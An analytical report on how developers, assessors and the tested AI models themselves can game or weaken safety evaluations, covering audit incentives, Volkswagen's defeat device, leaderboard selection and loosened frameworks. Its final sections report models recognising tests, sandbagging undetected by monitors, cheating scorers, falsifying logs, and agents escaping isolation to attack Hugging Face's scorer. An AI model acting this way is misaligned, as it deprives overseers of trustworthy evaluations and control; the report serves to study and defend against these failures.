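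Supporters expect competition among verifiers to improve the science of testing. This works if a developer's customers or insurers can tell which verifier is best, so that the developer gains from hiring it. Scholl points out that someone buying a building doesn't want it to burn down, but someone buying an AI product may bear little of the harm it could do to others. He adds that assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around but would also remove the competition that was supposed to drive innovation. That seems too pessimistic, because auditors in the Gujarat experiment had randomly assigned clients but still competed on accuracy, since they earned more if their readings were accurate. For AI, this would work only where someone can measure the right answer.

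**Whether a licence is lost soon enough.** Scholl says that punishment for the rating agencies was about a decade away and never large enough to threaten their survival. A calculation shows why the delay matters. Suppose an honest IVO earns $6 million in profit a year, while a lenient one attracts more clients and earns $10 million until it loses its licence after *T* years. If the owners discount future profits by 10 per cent a year, permanent honesty is worth $60 million (6 ÷ 0.1) and leniency is worth, in millions of dollars,

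10 × (1 − 1.1^−*T*)/0.1.

Leniency is worth only $17 million if an auditor loses its licence after two years, but if that takes ten years, leniency is worth $61 million and is the more profitable choice. It breaks even at about nine and a half years, or about five if the owners discount future profits by 20 per cent.

*Liability for Misuse of Models*, an essay on a similar proposal by Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has advised the White House, suggests making verifiers deposit capital that they could lose. In the example, forfeiting a $20 million deposit along with the licence would move the break-even point from nine and a half years to eleven and a half. Inspections that caught leniency within two years would deter it far more.

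**Whether verification should limit liability.** Supporters of voluntary schemes need to give developers a reason to join, and protection from lawsuits is a valuable one. Ball's proposal would protect certified developers when a customer misuses their model, but not if the developer was reckless or if its own model escaped and caused harm. If the government revoked a verifier's licence, every developer certified by that verifier would lose this protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax verifier, though a weak one if they expected revocation to take ten years.

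If approval shields a developer from lawsuits, victims lose the right to claim from a company that made a dangerous product because another company wrongly approved it. Lawsuits also give a developer a reason to do more than its verifier demands. A legislature that makes verification compulsory doesn't need to offer developers legal protection in return for taking part, so it can leave their liability unchanged, as the FRONTIER Act's section on IVOs does. California's final wording is a reasonable compromise for a voluntary scheme, since a court can give a thorough audit more weight than a superficial one.

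### Who will audit in Illinois

Illinois's yearly audits start in 2028, but the state has no licence, register or board for the auditors. James and Chase Malackowski, who founded an AI assurance company, wrote in The Korea Times that the Illinois law describes a profession that doesn't exist. They have an interest in creating one, but their survey of who could do the audits is useful.

| Candidate | Strength | What it lacks |
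|---|---|---|
| Large accounting firms | Experience in checking a company against a written framework | A method that combines auditing standards with knowledge of frontier models |
| AI evaluation groups | Technical depth | Practice in compliance audits, and often distance from the developers |
| Standards bodies | Published methods | They don't sign audits |

The Malackowskis say that many evaluation groups have research relationships with the developers and that Illinois forbids this. The law bans financial interests, so it might allow an unpaid research project, but it is less likely to allow a group that depends on a developer's contracts. An accounting firm could hire an evaluation group as a subcontractor, which would combine their skills but leave the group's conflicts in place.

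Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many qualified auditors there will be. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence. A rough calculation suggests that the audits wouldn't take many people. Apollo Research is using six people for four months at OpenAI, or two person-years. If eight developers each needed an audit of that size every year, the work would occupy 16 full-time auditors. The difficulty is finding people who understand frontier models, can audit a company and don't hope to work for it.

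A shortage of auditors also weakens any threat to remove a bad one. In 2005 KPMG admitted to helping clients evade taxes, and prosecutors accepted $456 million and a promise of reform instead of taking the firm to trial. Andersen's collapse had left only four large accounting firms, and officials feared losing another. If just two IVOs could audit the largest AI developers, revoking one's licence would give the other a monopoly, and it might have too few staff to take on the extra clients.

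## How developers and assessors game or weaken assessments

Even a licensed, independent auditor can approve a result that someone distorted before the audit. A developer can distort the result at any stage, from choosing which model to test to deciding whether the law applies. Assessors can also distort results, as the Gujarat auditors did when they reported polluting chimneys as clean. A developer that shops around for a lenient assessor may not need any other method.

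A misleading result can be an honest mistake. Suppose the invented developer's model can solve 80 of the 150 tasks, but the system card says 63. Someone may have altered the marks, which is fraud. The team may have run the test several times and published the lowest score, which may break no specific rule on testing. Or the grader may have rejected correct answers without anyone noticing, as the faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified did. The danger to the public is the same in each case, but a fine does little to prevent a mistake that nobody knows about.

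### Testing something other than the product

Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests is proven, because the company pleaded guilty. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market in 2006. They couldn't make one that met the new limit on nitrogen oxides and would also sell well, so they wrote software to cheat the test.

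The standard US emissions test puts a car on rollers and runs it through a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the pattern and ran the emissions controls at a level that passed. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Around 2012 parts began to fail in some cars, and engineers suspected that the test mode was straining the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when the software detected a test. They also made it monitor the angle of the steering wheel to help detect when a car was on rollers. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions.

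Researchers at West Virginia University found large discrepancies when they measured the emissions of Volkswagen's cars on the road, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, published in March 2014. Repeating the official test would never have exposed them. For the next 18 months, Volkswagen's staff gave regulators innocent-sounding technical explanations. The company admitted the truth in September 2015, after state and federal officials demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

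About 590,000 cars in the United States had the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and sentenced Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development, to four and a half years in prison, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025).

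The cars that Volkswagen submitted for testing had the same software as the cars it sold. An AI developer could similarly put a filter in front of its model that recognises known test questions and answers them badly, then release the model with the filter in place. The hashes of the tested and released versions would match, and secure hardware would attest to both. An assessor would need questions that the filter didn't recognise. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting audit criteria against gaming, and Volkswagen's published speed pattern shows why. The company's settlement requires it to test cars in use, with portable equipment of the kind that caught it. (An AI model may also learn to behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to.)

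Meta publicised a score from a model that it didn't release. When it launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it cited a rating of 1417 on LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Meta disclosed in its launch text, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, that the rating came from "an experimental chat version", but a reader could easily have assumed that the downloadable model would do about as well. Once LMArena added the released version, it came 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

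A Meta spokesperson replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants", according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The report adds that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena tightened its policy and released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained the model on test questions.

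In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). He was leaving to found his own company and criticised Meta's management in the same interview, but he was senior enough to know what had happened. His account suggests something worse than careless labelling. Still, no court or regulator has found that Meta deceived anyone, so the case belongs with those in which developers selected results in ways the rules allowed.

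Testing one version of a model and releasing another would matter much more in a safety evaluation than on a leaderboard that ranks models by how popular their answers are. A milder form of this substitution may be common in safety evaluations. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI often ran safety tests on checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, rather than on the final model. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched. That may well be true, but an outsider can't confirm it without testing both.

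### Reporting one result out of many

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined how companies came to do so well on Chatbot Arena. They combined records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 match-ups from the live site in early 2025 to identify models that companies were testing under false names. They found 27 such models from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. A company could keep the version that scored best and publish only its score.

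To test whether this helps, the team submitted two identical copies of one of its own models, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between their scores was noise. That is correct, but a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores gains from the noise. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of roughly 11. The best of 27 identical copies would on average score about two standard errors too high, or a little over 20 points.

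Singh and colleagues claim a larger effect based on a simulation, but they report its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ, which the researchers chose themselves. It estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users vote. The advantage from luck alone is therefore probably 10 or 20 points rather than 100. If the versions really differ, a company can gain more by finding the one that voters like best, which LMArena considers a legitimate use of the site.

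The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer may submit as many versions as the site has capacity for, and that in 2025 it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, and they began the study after noticing that one of its models appeared in few match-ups. They disclose this, and their experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their motives.

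Frequent testing can also help a company train for the test. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of the questions and votes on the site. When they replaced 70 per cent of a small model's training examples with data from the site, the share of comparisons it won on a related benchmark rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena points out that this benchmark consists of 500 fixed questions marked by an AI model, so the result may not carry over to live voting. The experiment still shows how a developer could improve its score on a familiar kind of test with little benefit on other tasks.

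The programmer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first reply avoided the main problem, that companies could withdraw bad scores unseen (Willison). LMArena has since said it would label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. The researchers want it to publish every score and to limit each company to about three private versions at a time.

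On a leaderboard, new votes gradually correct a lucky score. A safety evaluation usually ends when the developer publishes the result, so a lucky score can stand for as long as the model is on sale. Suppose the invented model's true success rate is exactly 50 per cent, and the developer draws ten independent sets of 150 tasks and tests the model on each. The standard error of one score is √(0.5 × 0.5/150), or about 4.1 percentage points. The lowest of ten such scores falls, on average, 1.54 standard errors below the true rate:

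50 − 1.54 × 4.1 ≈ 44 per cent.

A developer that published only the lowest score would therefore expect to report about 44 per cent for a model at the threshold. It would have about a one-in-four chance of reporting 42 per cent or less, compared with a 3 per cent chance from a single set. Even if the true rate were 55 per cent, the chance that at least one of the ten scores fell below the threshold would be about 63 per cent.

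If the developer runs the same 150 tasks ten times, its scores vary less than if it draws a new set each time, because the task selection doesn't change. With a standard deviation between runs of 2.5 tasks, as in the earlier example, the lowest of ten runs averages about 71 successes, or 47 per cent, which is still below the threshold. Extra tests mislead readers only when the developer hides some of them. If the developer had pooled its ten sets instead of choosing among them, it would have had 1,500 tasks and a standard error of only 1.3 points.

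### Weak tests and short ones

Testers often find little because they don't try hard enough, and this can be an honest mistake. In April 2024 Meta researchers published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding and exploiting software flaws. The best model scored 0.05 out of 1 on buffer overflows, a common type of flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Two months later Google's Project Zero, a security research team, described Naptime, a set-up that gave models a debugger, a way to run code, room to reason and several attempts. The best score on buffer overflow tasks rose from 0.05 to 1.00, and on a harder category from 0.24 to 0.76.

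Meta's researchers had described their method openly, which let Google's team improve on it. But anyone who had relied on the first scores would have badly misjudged the danger. A jump across the whole scale is exceptional, but smaller gains also matter in the running case, where eight points separate the invented model from its threshold. In a 2024 study, METR found that OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 had raised its success rate on a set of computer tasks by 26 percentage points. METR's own changes to prompts and tools added eight points, though that gain could have been due to chance.

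Good elicitation takes time. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its newest models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had days to evaluate o3, compared with six months for GPT-4 (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). One tester called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). Another person, who had tested GPT-4, told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

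OpenAI told the newspaper that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation could explain much of the difference, since a program can run in an afternoon what once took a team a week, but it doesn't replace the weeks in which specialists notice something odd and build a better attack. METR, which also tested o3 before its release, wrote that it had tested the model in a relatively short time with simple scaffolds, and that it expected more effort to produce higher scores. Readers can therefore treat METR's figures as a minimum, which they wouldn't know to do with a system card that omits the length of the tests.

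None of this shows that OpenAI broke a rule. The EU Code of Practice came out three months later, and its 20 business days are guidance for companies that sign it. The American state laws set no minimum time.

### Late and missing reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, its name for a short system card, about three weeks later. TechCrunch reported that outside experts found the card sparse and that the card didn't mention Google's safety framework. Google had earlier said that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Anyone could use the model in the meantime, so calling it experimental did not change the risk.

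OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. That policy is reasonable if the model adds no new danger, but OpenAI made that judgement itself, without publishing the evidence a system card would normally contain. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its model card six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, denied claims that it had done no tests for dangerous abilities. He may have been right, but the public had no evidence beyond his statement until xAI published the card.

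California has since made such delays riskier. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report no later than the day they deploy a new frontier model. The act doesn't count sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation as deployment, so a company might still try to avoid the requirement by calling a release "experimental". That argument would be weak for a model with millions of ordinary users.

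A published result can also leave out what readers need to interpret it. Anthropic's review of 141,006 evaluation runs found three security incidents, or about one in 47,000 runs. If only 1,000 of those runs had given the model a route to outside systems, the rate that matters would be three in 1,000. Anthropic disclosed the three incidents itself, and nothing suggests that it hid a fourth. But outsiders can't calculate the rate for runs with such a route while questions from Representative Casar's office about what the runs covered remain only partly answered.

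### Changing the rule

A developer that can't keep its model under a threshold can change the framework instead. It may have a good reason to, since early thresholds were partly guesswork. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two companies' frameworks and found that several commitments had become weaker or vaguer.

| Company and versions | Earlier commitment | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
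| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside teams would test the safeguards | The company "may" give outside teams unredacted copies of its publications |
| xAI | Notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency | The company "may" notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | A threshold for AI research set at, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress | "Substantially accelerating" progress compared with historical rates |
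| Google DeepMind | Safety cases (its written arguments that a model is safe enough) "will" be updated | They "may" be updated if the company thinks it necessary |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils review decisions | An "appropriate governance function" reviews them |

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, though they caution that a company can tighten its internal practice while simplifying what it publishes. Google DeepMind presented version 3.0 as a stronger framework, and that version did add a threshold for harmful manipulation. Because a framework can improve in some areas and weaken in others, outsiders need a list of every change, with reasons, to judge the net effect.

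Anthropic made a bigger change but explained it at length. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

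This argument has some force, because one company's pause would do little for public safety if a rival released an equally dangerous model a month later. But the old promise was most valuable when keeping it would hurt Anthropic, and a pause would hurt most when competition was close. The company also has a large commercial interest in accepting the argument. It did at least publish its reasons, which allowed outsiders to see what it had withdrawn and to disagree.

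Developers' policies included clauses tied to rivals' conduct before this change. Anthropic's previous policy said that if another developer went ahead without equivalent protections, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much a release adds to the risk competitors have already created, and Meta's threshold applies only if its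 model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe.

The Frontier Model Forum defends such flexibility because fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage without making anyone safer. But if every developer reasons this way, unprotected models can move far past a threshold in small steps. Suppose two developers have accepted a threshold of 50 per cent for extra safeguards, but each may skip them if its model scores no more than five points above the rival's best unprotected model. The first has an unprotected model at 49 per cent. The second releases one at 54, the first responds with one at 59, and two releases later the score is 69. That is 19 points past the threshold, although no release scored more than five points above the rival's best.

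A compliance audit would miss this, because each release followed the framework in force at the time. SB 53 helps a little by requiring large developers that materially change their frameworks to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the justification doesn't have to be convincing.

### Deciding that the law doesn't apply

New York City's Local Law 144 is an example of an audit law that leaves companies to judge for themselves whether it covers them. Since July 2023 the city has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women,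 the ratio for women is 0.7. American employment lawyers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law doesn't forbid employers to use a tool with such a ratio.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several can decide that it needs no audit, and outsiders can't easily check how much weight the recruiters give the score.

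Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers didn't conclude that the rest had broken the law, because some may have used no such tool and others may have decided that theirs was outside the definition. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or is exempt from it.

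Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason to reconsider whether the law applied to them. If many decided it didn't, the published audits overrepresented good results, even if each one was accurate.

In December 2025, New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of New York City's enforcement. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's information line about automated hiring tools didn't reach the right place. Applicants were also unlikely to complain because few would know that a program had rejected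 them.

The state AI safety laws leave companies less room than Local Law 144 does to decide that they are not covered. An investigator can check a developer's revenue in its accounts and its training computation in its records. To apply Local Law 144, she would have to reconstruct a recruiter's reasoning. But developers still calculate their own figures, and computation is an imperfect guide to danger. A developer could build a highly capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations and owe no transparency report for it. New York's registration of large developers will let outsiders see which companies accept that they are covered and ask about those that have not registered.

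### Matching the safeguard to the method

No safeguard in the table works against every method, and some can make a misleading claim more convincing, as attestation does when the developer hides its other runs. Logging every run helps only if the developer leaves none out, so the table pairs it with protection for employees who report a missing run.

| Method | Case and its standing | What would expose it | What would not |
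|---|---|---|---|
| Product recognises the test | Volkswagen: proven deceit | Unannounced tests with new tasks, and checks in ordinary use | Matching hashes, or repeating the published test |
| Special version tested | Llama 4 Maverick: allowed by the site's rules, poorly disclosed | Comparing hashes of the tested and released versions, or testing the released one | Marking the same answers again |
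| Best result selected | Private versions on Chatbot Arena: allowed, with the size of the effect in dispute | A test plan lodged in advance, complete logs, and protected whistleblowers | Attestation or proof of a single run |
| Weak elicitation | CyberSecEval 2: honest error | An outside team with model access, better tools and a larger budget | A compliance audit, or a signature given in good faith |
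| Too little time | OpenAI's o3: reported by testers, while OpenAI says it became more efficient | Dated records, staff interviews, and a required statement of how long testing took | A correct score |
| Late or missing report | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4: published after release | A legal deadline tied to the release date | Penalties for false statements, since the company has stated nothing |
| Loosened framework | xAI and Google DeepMind: no clear justification; Anthropic: reasons published | A dated archive of every version, and an adequacy assessment | A compliance audit against the current version |
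| Escaping coverage | Local Law 144: compliance often impossible to judge | Measurable criteria, a public list of covered companies, and inspections that don't wait for complaints | Stricter rules for auditors whom nobody hires |

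## When the tested model distorts the result

In the running case, the score of 42 per cent can mislead even if the officer signs in good faith, the tasks are sound, and an outside team repeats the test and gets the same score. The model may behave differently in a test than in use, or earn marks without doing the tasks as intended. Repeating the test then reproduces the error, and neither a signature nor a fine can prevent it.

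| Problem | What happens | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | The model recognises that it is in a test | None by itself, but the model may then behave differently |
| Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging | The model does worse than it can, because a high score would conflict with some objective | Too low |
| Exploitation of the scorer, or reward hacking | The model earns marks through a shortcut that the testers did not intend | Usually too high |

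A model can recognise a test and still do its best. It can also exploit a scorer without recognising a test, just as it might pass a customer's automatic checks without fixing their software. In a test of dangerous abilities, the main worry is that the model will underperform and look safer than it is. In a test of behaviour, the main worry is that a model that recognises the test will behave better than it would with a real user.

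### How often models recognise a test

In a September 2025 study on training models not to break rules in secret, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent in an experimental training run. The training seemed to work, but the models also broke fewer rules when they believed they were being tested, so the researchers couldn't rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

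Models can also spot tests when someone asks them to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score was how often it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These scores depend on the questions used, because questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another.

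A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested unless prompted. To measure unprompted awareness, testers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or look for signs of awareness in its internal activity. The table draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and on Anthropic's figures as reported by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

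| Model and setting | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Apollo's tests | Written reasoning that mentions a test | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests, same effort setting | The same | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests, maximum effort | The same | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated coding work at OpenAI | The same | 9.6% |
| Several models, the real work behind that simulation | The same | 0.76% |
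| Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's audits | Internal signs of awareness that shaped a choice | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's audits | The same | 43% |

The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. But the rise from one model to the next is hard to dismiss.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that because Astra showed so much evaluation awareness (recognising that it was being tested), low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give a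 verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned tests too often for the results to be reliable.

Direct evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task telling the model that it was part of a benchmark. The share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are in a test, it has little effect on what they do.

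Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of whether six models respected warnings that blocked their work. All six did worse in the test than in comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could only roughly match tests with real cases.

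The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects in simulated hacking exercises. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know whether this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the finding is much weaker evidence about its behaviour in real use. But a model that misbehaves only when it believes its environment is simulated is still dangerous if it can mistake a real environment for a simulation. In earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

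There is better evidence that models can deliberately underperform than that they are inclined to. Apollo put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead its developer to remove its abilities or block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still answered at least 99.6 per cent of the questions correctly. But it showed clear signs of recognising an alignment test in 52 per cent of these samples and in none of the comparison samples, so it may have done well because it recognised the test's purpose. When testers told Astra to underperform, it did so without the monitoring software detecting it. A clean report from the software therefore wouldn't rule out deliberate underperformance, though the result doesn't show that Astra would underperform without such an instruction.

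### Three answers from one test

When METR (2026) assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had trouble with scores that might be too high. As it had for GPT-5, METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it could complete half the time. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than it had caught any other public model tested with the same scaffold.

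| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and puts the estimate far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving the cheating out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval stretches to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. All three figures also depend on how much of the cheating METR caught.

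METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That was reasonable, but the conclusion depended partly on the developer's own figures, and a long-term trend can't reliably predict the abilities of a model that departs from it. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the assessment as formal oversight.

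The same choice could decide the outcome in the running case. Suppose the model tried to cheat on 18 of the 150 tasks and the developer marked all 18 as failures, giving a score of 42 per cent. Excluding those tasks would raise the score to 48 per cent (63 of 132), and counting them as successes would raise it to 54 per cent (81 of 150). A safety framework therefore needs to specify in advance how to count cheating. This is difficult in a hacking test because a model that breaks into the marking system has shown some ability to hack, even if it's not the ability the task was supposed to measure.

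### What drove the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began with agents trying to pass a test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark, so they looked for a general way to make the scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

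The agents also expected the scorer to check how they had reached each answer, though METR understands that OpenAI had not set up this check. The agents' beliefs about the scoring, including mistaken ones, therefore affected what they did. The incident is also another reason to remove broken tasks before a test, since a persistent model given an impossible task can do little except give up or look for a way around it.

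About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined contained records that agents had falsified. The examples it found were small trials, aimed at fooling the automatic scorer rather than people, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more extensive falsification. Sealing a falsified log with a hash would only preserve the false record, so testers also need a log that the model can't access.

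### What assessors can do

Assessors can start by reading the full logs, including the model's written reasoning, and sorting the results by whether the model mentioned being tested. Suppose the invented model mentioned it in 60 of the 150 tasks and solved 15 of those, or 25 per cent. It solved 48 of the other 90, or 53 per cent. At that rate, it would have solved 80 of the 150 and crossed the threshold. An honest assessor would have to report this gap, even though it doesn't prove that the model held back. The tasks that looked artificial may also have been harder.

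People reading the logs can also miss the problem. OpenAI says that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs. Li and colleagues note that models that don't reason in writing before they answer mention tests less than 1 per cent of the time, though their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of being tested.

A comparison with real use avoids some of this, but a new model has no record of real use before its release. OpenAI therefore took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue them in a simulation. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement remained when OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model had mentioned a test. A judging model mistook Astra's simulated work for the original 42.6 per cent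 of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. This method suits common behaviour better than rare dangers, because a company's own staff rarely ask a model to help them attack someone.

With access to a model's internals, assessors can suppress the signals associated with evaluation awareness and rerun the test. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and saw modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, including cooperation with misuse, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggested that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than its tests suggest, or that its suspicion of being tested may be part of how it recognises harmful requests. For tests of ability, assessors can also briefly train a copy of the model on similar tasks. If a little training raises the score sharply, the model may already have had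 the ability.

None of these checks is conclusive, so a report should state which ones the assessors used and what doubt remains. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognises a test but gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much less to trust the results.

METR points out that a clean result can be ambiguous too. GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassured METR, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If a future model showed much less misbehavior, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide it.

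### Whether the officer can still sign

The officer's statement gave ranges for the model's success rate, but those ranges covered only luck in the choice of tasks. They assumed that the model did its best and that every mark meant what it appeared to mean. If she knows about the 60 tasks and the 18 attempts to cheat, her statement needs four additions:

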